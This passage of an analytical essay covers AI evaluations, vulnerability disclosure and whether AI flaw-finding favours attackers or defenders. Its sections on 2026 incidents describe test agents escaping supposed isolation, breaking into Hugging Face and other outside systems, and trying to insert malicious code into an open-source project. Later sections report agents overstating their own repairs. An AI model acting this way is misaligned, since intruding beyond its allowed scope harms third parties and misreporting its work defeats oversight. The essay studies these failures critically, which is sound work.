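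An evaluator needs no outside permission to attack a copy of a program on its own machine, although a commercial license may restrict reverse engineering. Noticing a flaw while using a cloud service is also harmless, and OpenAI's disclosure policy allows for it. But attacking the service to confirm the flaw requires the vendor's permission, because the vendor owns the machines.

Bounty programs typically list the websites and apps that people may test, and forbid anything that could interrupt service or expose customers' data. These limits are harder to keep with an AI agent. Happe and colleagues point out that a traditional testing tool has a known set of actions and an operator who sets its targets, while nobody can list an agent's actions beforehand. An evaluator who uses an agent on a bounty target should block its access to every address outside the program's scope, because the agent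 might not follow an instruction to stay within it.

An owner who hasn't given permission for a test can't tell a well-meaning tester from an attacker, so the security team has to treat the intrusion as hostile.

An evaluator is responsible for an accidental breach even though nobody chose the target, because the evaluator chose the test conditions, such as whether the model had internet access and whether anyone was watching. The evaluator is less to blame, though, than someone who intended the breach.

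### The law in outline

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder* (2026), it prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or beyond the access one has. Offenders can face criminal penalties, and victims who suffer enough damage can sue. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026), says a person who knowingly used a previously unknown flaw to enter another organization's systems would undoubtedly be committing a crime.

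Since 2022, Justice Department policy has directed federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. The policy does not change the Act or prevent states from prosecuting or victims from suing.

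The policy is also a poor fit for capability evaluations. An evaluator accesses a system to measure a model, not to secure the system. An evaluator who turned off a model's safeguards and left it connected to the internet would also struggle to show that the test was designed to avoid harm.

In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to try to get into programs or data knowing that the access is unauthorized. As passed, the Act has no defense for well-meaning researchers, and British security companies have campaigned for years to add one.

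Many bounty programs include a "safe harbor", a promise to treat research that follows the program's rules as authorized and not to sue over it. The promise binds only the organization that makes it. If a test of a shop's website also damages the hosting company's systems, the shop's safe harbor doesn't cover that damage.

Legislators wrote these laws for people who choose their targets. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the US Act when an autonomous agent did the hacking. A federal appeals court dealt with a related question in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose web browser includes an AI agent. It held that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" a website.

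In an evaluation, the evaluator who starts the run is the closest thing to a user. If a court extended the ruling in this way, it could treat the evaluator as the one who accessed the victim's system. A prosecutor would still have to show that the access was intentional, and Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the judges urged caution about extending the Act to new technologies. A conviction for a true accident therefore seems unlikely. But if an evaluator knows that earlier runs escaped and starts more under similar conditions, it is harder to call the next breach an accident.

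### Tests that reached outsiders in 2026

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's technical report shows how many chances the company had to stop it:

- By May 26, agents had reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be sealed off, and an internal team noticed some of this.
- On June 27, a security alert led responders to a cyber evaluation that was misusing OpenAI's copy of Artifactory. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
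- On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of that copy, and took it offline.
- On July 6, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog.
- On July 7, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.
- On July 8, agents got out to the internet again.
- From July 11 to 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- On July 19, OpenAI detected suspicious activity. It informed Hugging Face the next day and the public on July 21.

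The agents obtained credentials and limited internal data from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents had also used accounts on four other services. Above the Law reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and contacted law enforcement. It disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI had recognized that its own models were involved. OpenAI later shut down the main model involved and tightened its controls, which slowed its research somewhat.

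OpenAI's report to JFrog about a flaw in Artifactory was prompt and useful, but OpenAI still had to find out why its agents were attacking the software and whether they could do it another way. It restarted the tests one day after reporting the flaw. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. A patching routine could encourage this mistake if staff treat reporting a flaw to the vendor as the end of an incident.

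OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered the real systems of outside organizations. These runs affected three organizations, the first in April. In the worst incident, a model gained access to several hundred rows of one company's data. In another, code from the test ran on 15 outside systems.

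Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began the review, and notified the organizations four days later. The two it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions. The tests had used an environment run by Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet when Anthropic believed it was not.

The third set of breaches happened at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a test that ran from July 25 to 28, for which AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting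 harm. It stopped the runs within an hour of being alerted, worked with GitHub to clean up, and contacted the people affected.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Those 17 occurred in nine of its 43 runs, though many came from a single line of activity that later agents picked up. AISI's test began four days after OpenAI's announcement and two days after Anthropic had stopped its own tests. AISI's job is to spot such risks, but it apparently did not see OpenAI's incident as a reason to turn off internet access at once.

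About 8% of runs at AISI reached outsiders, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's review. These figures don't show how much isolation helps, because they cover different models and tasks, and most of Anthropic's runs were probably never connected to the internet. But even one in 23,500 is a poor safety record for a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests.

In *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. The incident may not have involved a cybersecurity test. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

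Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), of the security firm Asymmetric Security, spent 48 hours tracing the activity through public records for their *Rogue Agents Investigation*. They concluded that the agents were originally researching public health and other statistics, "possibly as part of an evaluation". They also found signs that agents had probed the websites of other institutions, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Mayo Clinic. Some records were missing, so the team could not rule out access to sensitive data. If this was an evaluation, rules that apply only to cyber evaluations would not have covered it.

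On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its tests poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. It also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the state and that the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

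The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Its claims concern how OpenAI ran and described its tests, so the state may not have to settle whether a company "intentionally" accesses the systems its agents break into.

California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. Many of those incidents may never have reached an outsider's systems. If the allegation is true, though, published incidents are a poor guide to how often tests go wrong.

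### Do useful finds excuse breaches?

The fear that a patching routine would make unauthorized testing seem normal can be put as an argument in four steps:

1. Tests that go out of bounds sometimes find real flaws.
2. People then count those flaws in the evaluator's favor, as something gained from the breach.
3. Evaluators and their managers therefore become more willing to risk another breach.
4. With less caution, more tests reach outsiders.

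A patching routine would strengthen the second step, because it gives each flaw a recognized value.

Only one of the 2026 incidents clearly supports the first step, the one in which OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and in Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic says its models used basic techniques and did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities. AISI reports no useful flaw from its incident, and no one seems to have credited the Australian case with finding one. Most of these breaches therefore can't be excused by a useful discovery.

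JFrog's account of the Artifactory flaws illustrates the second step. JFrog says the incident offers an optimistic lesson, which is that AI models are becoming extraordinarily good at finding zero-days. Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws first, if vendors respond immediately.

JFrog is right about the ability, and it never defends the break-in. But it says little about how the break-in harmed Hugging Face, and a story about fast repair is more flattering to JFrog than one about flaws in its product. A reader could easily conclude that the world got the fixes in return for the attack.

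The agents found the Artifactory flaws in a copy that belonged to OpenAI, so OpenAI could have reported them all even if its agents had never touched Hugging Face. The intrusion did reveal flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, but Hugging Face could have learned of them through a test it had agreed to, at a time that suited it.

Others were less positive. Besides California's lawsuit and the Australian prime minister's reaction, Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* criticized the "lax state of safeguards" around testing agents. But the chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim of the incident, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and said the incident proved that AI safety needs openness and broad access to AI for defenders, a view the company already held.

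The third step has the least support. Evaluators did tolerate too much risk before July, but apparently not because their tests were finding valuable flaws. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that its staff let the June run continue for that reason. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. AISI, at least, tolerated the risk out of habit and because there had been no earlier accidents.

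Since July, evaluators have become more cautious. Anthropic stopped its tests, OpenAI accepted slower research, and AISI now requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. This caution may fade, and five months is too short to tell. But if useful finds made people more tolerant of breaches, that should have been visible in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI was sued.

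The argument is stronger as a warning about incentives. Suppose better isolation costs $200,000 and prevents a 5% chance of a breach that would cost the evaluator $5 million and outsiders $3 million. Isolation is worth paying for, even for the evaluator alone, because it saves the evaluator $250,000 on average. But if publicity for the flaws found in a breach were worth $2 million to the evaluator, the breach would cost it only $3 million, or $150,000 on average, and isolation would no longer pay for itself. Isolation would still be worthwhile overall, because a breach would still cost outsiders $3 million.

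These figures are invented, but they show how credit for finding flaws can weaken caution without anyone deciding that breaches are acceptable. Credit can also come from outside a patching routine. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that, after the July disclosures, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful models. There is no sign that they were right, but their suspicion makes sense only because a break-in can advertise a model.

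Large enough fines could have the opposite effect. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court could count far more violations, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, which could cost the company much more.

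### Limiting the routine to isolated copies and permitted targets

Supporters of a patching routine can reply that it doesn't have to involve anyone else's systems. Evaluators could accept only flaws found in open-source code, isolated copies and targets whose owners have agreed to the test, much as Anthropic's disclosure policy already does. This answers the worry about deliberate testing, because an evaluator who attacked a bank's website without permission would get no help from the routine and no credit for the result.

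The limit is less effective at preventing accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both believed their tests were isolated, so a rule requiring isolated copies would not have stopped them. Someone has to check that the test machines cannot reach the internet, both before each evaluation and while it runs. Anthropic says that careful checks of every route to the internet and live monitoring would have helped reveal its problem sooner.

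Clear instructions to the model are a weaker safeguard. Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have gone online if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. But when AISI (2026) later replayed its own scenario, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. AISI concludes that the test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

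Monitoring has to be fast enough to stop an attack. OpenAI detected the Hugging Face intrusion six days after it ended, and Anthropic found its earliest incident about three months late. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detecting an incident afterward "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

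These controls make breaches rarer, but some tests will still go out of bounds, and some of those will find a serious flaw. The evaluator still has to report it. Courts sometimes exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, so that the police gain nothing by breaking the rules. Barring these flaws from the routine could deter evaluators in the same way, but it would leave the software's users exposed, and they did nothing wrong.

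An evaluator can give up the credit for a flaw its model found out of bounds. It should decline any bounty, leave the flaw out of its published totals, and tell the vendor how the model found it. It should also notify the owner of every system the model entered, even owners who have nothing to do with the flaw. Evaluators would lose some deserved recognition, since checking and reporting these flaws takes the same work as any others. That loss seems small, because they would still get full credit for flaws found in bounds.

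People outside the evaluation team should then review the breach, and similar tests should stay paused until the review is finished. This rule would have kept OpenAI from resuming its cyber evaluations on July 7, when leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how the agents were working together. OpenAI and Anthropic both later asked METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, for outside reviews. A review that starts only after an attack becomes public is too late to prevent it, so the evaluator should arrange one in advance.

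A very valuable find could probably still excuse a lapse to some extent, since people judge decisions partly by their results. A manager whose team has just prevented an attack on thousands of companies will be reluctant to discipline anyone. Publishing the number of breaches next to the number of fixed flaws would help, because outsiders could see whether breaches were increasing. California alleges a gap between 80 incidents and 27, which is a reason to have someone other than the evaluator check the count.

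With these limits, the sixth premise is reasonably secure. The breaches of 2026 came from poor isolation, slow responses and outdated judgments about risk, and they happened when there was little reward for finding flaws. A routine that accepted every real flaw on equal terms would increase that reward and make the premise much weaker.

### Patching systems without their owners

Owners install fixes slowly, which raises the question of whether someone else should install them. In its October 2026 post on the PHP flaws, OpenAI asked the public for advice on several matters, including, Zorz reports, whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to patch systems that they "own or are authorized to manage" but can no longer log in to as administrators. OpenAI also described a possible future in which permanent scanning of the whole internet finds vulnerable systems and either alerts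 their owners or patches the systems directly.

OpenAI's question about lost access is fairly easy to answer when a company has lost the password to its own server. The company may break in, just as people may break into their own homes. The answer is less clear when a contractor manages the system for someone else. A contract to maintain a clinic's computers may not cover breaking into them, and the clinic may prefer to shut a machine down. The contractor should get the owner's written agreement first, ideally in the original contract.

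Scanning can be harmless or intrusive. Shadowserver reads a server's build date, which is much less intrusive than breaking in. But to be sure that the server is vulnerable, a scanner might have to try the flaw, which would mean testing someone else's system without permission. Sending an alert after a harmless scan is a good idea even if the alert is sometimes wrong.

Patching a stranger's system goes much further, but there is a case for it. Owners who leave a server unpatched also endanger the people whose data it holds and anyone attackers target from it. Suppose that, of 100,000 unpatched servers, attackers are about to break into 20% and a remote patch would crash 0.5%. Patching first would prevent up to 20,000 break-ins and cause 500 crashes, so by a simple count it is better to patch.

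However, the person installing the patch can't tell from outside what each server does. One of the 500 might control equipment in a hospital, and its crash could do more harm than the theft of many databases. Its owner may have held back the update to avoid such a crash. And because the owner never agreed to the patch, someone would have to decide who pays for the damage.

In 2003 someone released Welchia, a computer worm that removed another worm and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It spread without anyone's permission, and its traffic disrupted networks. The FBI was more careful in 2021, when it got a court's approval before removing attackers' backdoors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers in the United States. It did not ask the owners first or patch the servers, but it tried to notify the owners afterward.

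The FBI's approach suggests reasonable conditions for an exception. The government should act only with a court's approval and only when attacks are already under way, and its change should be as small and as easy to reverse as possible. It should tell the owners promptly and pay for anything it breaks. Even then, removing an intruder's tools is easier to justify than installing new software, because the owner is unlikely to depend on them.

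A permanent system that patched the whole internet would meet few of these conditions. It would need working ways into a vast number of computers, so anyone who took control of it could attack them all. If AI agents did the work, they would have standing permission to break into strangers' systems. Their operators would have to trust them to make the repair and do nothing else, and the incidents of 2026 give little reason for that trust.

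Owners could instead agree to fixes in advance. A hosting company might offer customers a lower price if they let it install urgent security fixes, or an operator might sign up for a service that scans and patches its servers. These arrangements would miss forgotten servers, whose owners never sign up and which often need fixes most. If its contract allows, a hosting company could disconnect a dangerous forgotten server from the internet until somebody claims it. This interrupts the service but doesn't require anyone to break into the server.

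## Whether AI flaw-finding helps defenders more than attackers

A fix that takes ten weeks protects users if attackers need twenty weeks to find and exploit the flaw, but helps them much less if attackers need two. The value of a patching routine therefore depends on attackers' speed as well as defenders', and AI is increasing both. Scholars call the relative ease of attack and defense the offense-defense balance.

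### Three different balances

People who say that AI favors one side may be comparing how quickly each side finds flaws, how easily each can turn a known flaw into an attack or a fix, or how much harm attackers ultimately do. These comparisons can give different answers even for a single flaw. JFrog fixed CVE-2026-82329 in Artifactory before anyone reported an attack, so defenders were ahead in finding and repairing it. But attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days, when most self-hosted copies probably still lacked the fix.

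Defenders' clearest advantages are in finding flaws. A vendor has the source code and the engineers who wrote it, while attackers who study a closed product have only the finished program. AI developers can also give vendors a new model before releasing it to the public. A given version of a program has a finite number of flaws, so each repair leaves attackers with one fewer.

These advantages have limits. Anyone can read open-source code, and SLYP found every vulnerable function in its Windows test without the source code. Early access ends when the model, or an equally capable one, becomes public. Developers also keep adding code, which brings new flaws.

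Attackers have the advantage later in the process. They can succeed with one good flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. Attackers can also study each fix to learn about the flaw, then exploit it against users who are slow to install the update. The one-flaw advantage is smaller against well-defended products. An attack on a modern phone may need several flaws in combination, so fixing any one of them can stop the attack.

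### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, treat the expected success of an attack as a function of how much the attacker and the defender each invest. They ask how it changes when both investments grow but the ratio between them stays the same.

One example from Garfinkel and Dafoe is a country that builds a wall along its border. If it can afford to cover only half the border, attackers go around the wall. Doubling the spending closes the gap, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the first. They conclude from simple models of invasions and cyberattacks that growing investment favors attackers when investment is low, because attackers get better at exploiting gaps, and favors defenders when it is high, because few gaps remain.

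In software, a gap is a flaw that attackers know about and defenders have not fixed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side, searching independently, finds a share *f* of them. If defenders fix a share *s* of the flaws they find, attackers are left on average with

100 × *f* × (1 − *s* × *f*)

usable flaws. The table shows this number for different values of *f* and *s*.

| Share each side finds | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix half | Defenders fix 12% |
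|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 87 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, more searching by both sides helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and helps defenders after that. More searching never reduces the number of flaws attackers can use if defenders fix half or less of what they find.

Firefox could reach the stage that favors defenders because Mozilla can fix hundreds of flaws in a month, but many other projects may not reach it. Under Anthropic's routine, maintainers had patched 12% of reported flaws by November.

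The example leaves out new code and better models, which both add to the flaws attackers can find. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects code to become harder to exploit than ever, but only after a "critical window of risk". DeSouza is an executive at Google Cloud, which sells security products, but the prediction fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument.

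The example also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same model, they will find many of the same flaws, and the outcome depends more on who acts first.

### A head start for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats this race as a game with three players. An AI developer first decides how long defenders will have a new model before attackers get it. A defender and an attacker then compete over one or more flaws.

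Each round of the game stands for a week, in which each player can attempt one step. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. Users then install the patch at a steady rate over nine weeks. The attacker can either find the flaw and build an attack, or work back from the defender's patch once it is released.

The model takes the weekly chances of success at each step as inputs, but nobody has measured them. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five different security experts and estimate the chances from benchmark results. For Mythos Preview, the average estimates were 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for building an attack, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it.

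A step with a 31% weekly chance of success takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks, on average. Adding up the steps shows how long each side needs, leaving aside attacks that start from the patch:

| Models in use | Attacker has a working attack | Defender releases a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
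| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

When both sides in the game moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 on the game's scale, while the defender's losses barely changed. When the defender got Mythos Preview 24 weeks early, the frequency returned to 0.27 and the defender's losses fell by about a quarter. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders gain from having a better model than attackers have, not from better models in general.

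They attribute the result to the defender's longer list of steps, but the defender also had more steps with GPT-4o and was still slightly faster on average. The attacker pulls ahead in the table because the estimated chance of building an attack rose more than sixfold between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, while the chances of writing and testing a patch roughly tripled. If the estimates overstate how much more the attacker's chance improved, equal access is less dangerous than it appears in the game.

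The best head start fell from 24 weeks (168 days) to 12 weeks when the game had one flaw instead of two. It also depends on an assumed penalty for delaying the release, so the 24 weeks shouldn't be read as a recommendation. The finding that some head start is better than none is more robust. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated chances at random, a head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which two models they compared.

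The game also has a single defender, while in reality early access reaches only some of the people who need it. A volunteer maintainer outside Project Glasswing got no head start from Mythos Preview unless Anthropic or a partner scanned the maintainer's project and sent usable reports. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between AI developers for later work, so in their game no rival can end the head start by releasing an equally good model.

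Capability evaluations usually take place during this head start. An evaluator who reports a flaw at once, instead of waiting for the model's release, gives the maintainer time to fix it while most attackers still have weaker models. The evaluator could also tell the maintainer roughly when the model will become public, since that date may matter more than the disclosure deadline.

### When attackers multiply faster than repairs

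*The Oracle's Gambit* models one attacker, but news of a useful flaw tends to attract more. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) model this in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* with what they call a queue of branching processes. The queue contains the flaws waiting for a patch, and each branching process represents the growing number of attackers drawn to a flaw.

New flaws appear at rate *γ*. Defenders discover each one at rate *δ*, then patch them one at a time at rate *μ*. Because new flaws keep joining the queue, its effective speed is only *μ* − *γ*. Each active attacker draws in others at rate *λ*, and exploits the flaw and leaves at rate *θ*, so the crowd grows at rate *λ* − *θ*. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if

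*λ* − *θ* < *δ* and *λ* − *θ* < *μ* − *γ*.

Defenders therefore have to outpace the crowd in both discovery and patching. If they discover flaws too slowly, no amount of extra patching capacity helps. A few flaws that stay open for a very long time and attract many attackers are enough to make the average unbounded.

In the team's main example, the crowd grows at 0.15, defenders discover flaws at 0.25, and the effective patching speed is 0.20. Each flaw is exploited 34 times on average. The team then supposes that AI doubles the rates at which attackers arrive and defenders discover and patch flaws. The effective patching speed rises to 1.20, which is more than fast enough, but the crowd now grows at 0.55, faster than the discovery rate of 0.50, so the average number of exploits per flaw becomes unbounded.

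This result depends on what AI leaves unchanged. The team held constant the rate at which attackers exploit a flaw and leave, to isolate the other effects. That is why the crowd's growth more than tripled while its attraction only doubled. Putting other values into the same formula gives very different results:

| Rates that double | Average exploits per flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| Attackers' arrival, defenders' discovery and patching | Unbounded |
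| The same, plus attackers' exploiting and leaving | About 7 |
| All of these, plus the appearance of new flaws | 34 |

In the last row, everything happens twice as fast, so the total per flaw stays the same. Equal improvement on both sides can help attackers, help defenders or change nothing, depending on which activities AI speeds up.

Unlimited growth is also unrealistic, because there are only so many attackers and targets. The team's second version lets attackers' interest fade over time, which keeps the average finite. Both versions stop counting attacks on a flaw when its patch is finished, so they leave out attacks on users who haven't installed the patch. Those attacks are a large part of the problem for self-hosted software.

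The more practical result is that defenders who can shift resources freely between discovery and patching minimize exploits by making *δ* equal to *μ* − *γ*. Anthropic's routine looks far from this balance, since its models produce candidate flaws much faster than maintainers patch them. An extra dollar would probably do more good if spent on patching than on discovery. Landolt and colleagues' results support this, since the chances of testing and writing patches most affected how often attacks succeeded.

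### Agents attacking and repairing the same flaws

Both models rely on assumed rates. Heldt and colleagues measured how well AI agents exploit and fix flaws, using five test environments whose solutions were not public. Four involved real flaws the team had investigated, and the fifth was a variant it had built.

Agents had three hours for each task. Fixed grading programs, not AI judges, scored the results from 0 to 1 with partial credit. A repair also had to keep the software working. Seven combinations of model and agent software completed enough tasks to compare the two roles.

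Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments (0.50 to 0.33 and 0.38 to 0.32). Attack scores were higher in the other three, and in two of those no repair earned any credit. Systems also differed in which score was higher. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 for attack and 0.23 for repair.

Three models from Chinese companies, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max and GLM-5.3, had attack scores of 0.52 to 0.59, close to that of Opus 5. Attackers may therefore have good alternatives when one developer restricts its model, which would shorten the head start described in *The Oracle's Gambit*.

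The team also tested three systems on 209 published memory flaws. An attack counted if it reproduced observable signs of the flaw, and a repair counted if it removed them:

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) |

In the same agent software, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks than the older GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs, although 34 flaws still had no successful repair. Newer models may therefore help attackers more at this stage, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

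Results also varied by type of flaw. Opus 4.7 attacked all 20 flaws in which a program uses memory after releasing it, but repaired only 11. On separate cryptographic tasks, repair scores were higher than attack scores in both environments.

In another experiment, attackers and defenders took turns. Attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, but a patch that failed to build or broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker. Attackers could also read the patch. Many rounds continued earlier sessions, so the 117 are not independent trials.

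In 524 tests of software in which the defender had already stopped the original attack, another attack still worked 92 times (18%). Some of these tests covered unfinished repairs, so the share among final patches may be lower. Even so, checking a patch against only the original attack isn't enough.

Agents also judged their own repairs poorly. They reported completely repairing a nonpublic flaw in 12 cases, but the grading program gave less than full credit in nine of them. Hints about the flaw's location raised repair scores in three of the five environments and did not change them in the other two. A report that points to the faulty code may therefore help a maintainer who uses AI to write the fix.

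The two scores are not directly comparable, because building an attack and writing a safe repair have different standards of success. Heldt and colleagues also chose software they knew well, so their averages don't describe software in general. The study covers only the step from flaw to attack or fix. A model with a low repair score may still help defenders by finding flaws first, and a successful attack in a test harms no one.

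### What attackers did with AI in 2026

Real attackers have begun using AI to develop attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on May 11, describes the first zero-day attack tool that the group believes criminals developed with AI. The group found it among exploits that well-known criminals planned to use on a mass scale. The tool could bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source program for managing computer systems, but only if the attacker already had a valid password.

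Google told the vendor about the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the attack. The criminals may have failed anyway, since SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that errors in their implementation likely got in the way. A patch has since come out.

Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and build the attack. Its published evidence is the style of the attack code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

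The flaw was a logic error: the developer had made a wrong assumption about what the software could trust. Google says that older automated tools look mainly for crashes and similar signs, while language models are better at detecting when code contradicts its developer's intention. Defenders have spent years removing memory errors with automated testing, but have had no comparable way to find logic errors. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, logic errors may still be at the stage where more searching helps attackers.

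One planned attack doesn't show how common such cases are. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) looks at the wider picture, using data from January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives the main figures:

| | 2025 | 2026, January to August |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that attackers exploited | 127 | 141 |
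| Average per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days exploited per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk | 28 | 75 |

Monthly disclosures also more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. That low share is not very reassuring, because disclosing thousands of extra minor flaws can lower it even when attacks are increasing.

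Most of the increase seems to come from published flaws. If Google's totals include all the zero-days, the other exploited flaws rose from about three a month to nearly seven. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the researchers, who say it is possible but not established that attackers find it easier to use AI to study patches and announcements than to discover new flaws.

The danger is that attackers can exploit AI-found flaws soon after they are made public. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week. Attackers can move even faster, as in a 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. According to Cosandal and colleagues, an attacker used hundreds of AI agents, got into a first real system in under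 four hours, and compromised at least 440 installations.

VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026 are less alarming. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. The 1.3% figure is higher than Google's 0.23% partly because VulnCheck counts exploitation more broadly. It counted nearly 500 exploited flaws in those six months.

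The median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, and the number exploited within a month stayed at roughly 200. VulnCheck therefore sees no surge in the earliest attacks, even though disclosures have multiplied.

Garrity concludes from these data that advanced AI is, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before the software's makers do. That seems right for finding flaws, but it doesn't settle who benefits overall, because Google's figures suggest that attackers are gaining most after flaws are published.

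Neither dataset measures harm directly. Each counts a flaw once, whether attackers used it against one company or 10,000. The main benefit of a patching routine is preventing attacks, but nobody can count the attacks that never happened because defenders fixed a flaw first.

### Which software favors each side

The evidence points in different directions for different kinds of software:

| Software | Who seems to be ahead | Main reason |
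|---|---|---|
| Browsers with large teams | Defenders | Many engineers and automatic updates |
| Cloud services | Defenders | The vendor can fix every copy at once |
| Self-hosted servers and network devices | Attackers, once a fix is public | Users install fixes slowly |
| Open-source projects with few maintainers | Attackers | Reports arrive faster than repairs |
| New AI tools | Probably attackers | Developers add code and flaws quickly |

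Attackers already concentrate on products that many customers run themselves. Of the exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded, 163 were in systems for managing website content and 68 were in devices at the edge of company networks. Google counted 2,076 flaws in AI-related software over the 20 months, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. The *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Garrity, 2026) lists 28 flaws in AI products that attackers have already exploited.

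Flaws found with AI also seem to be more serious. Half of the AI-found flaws Google identified would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because of what researchers direct their agents to examine, and many flaws found with AI never appear in public data. Still, a more serious flaw poses a greater danger if it becomes public before users have the fix.

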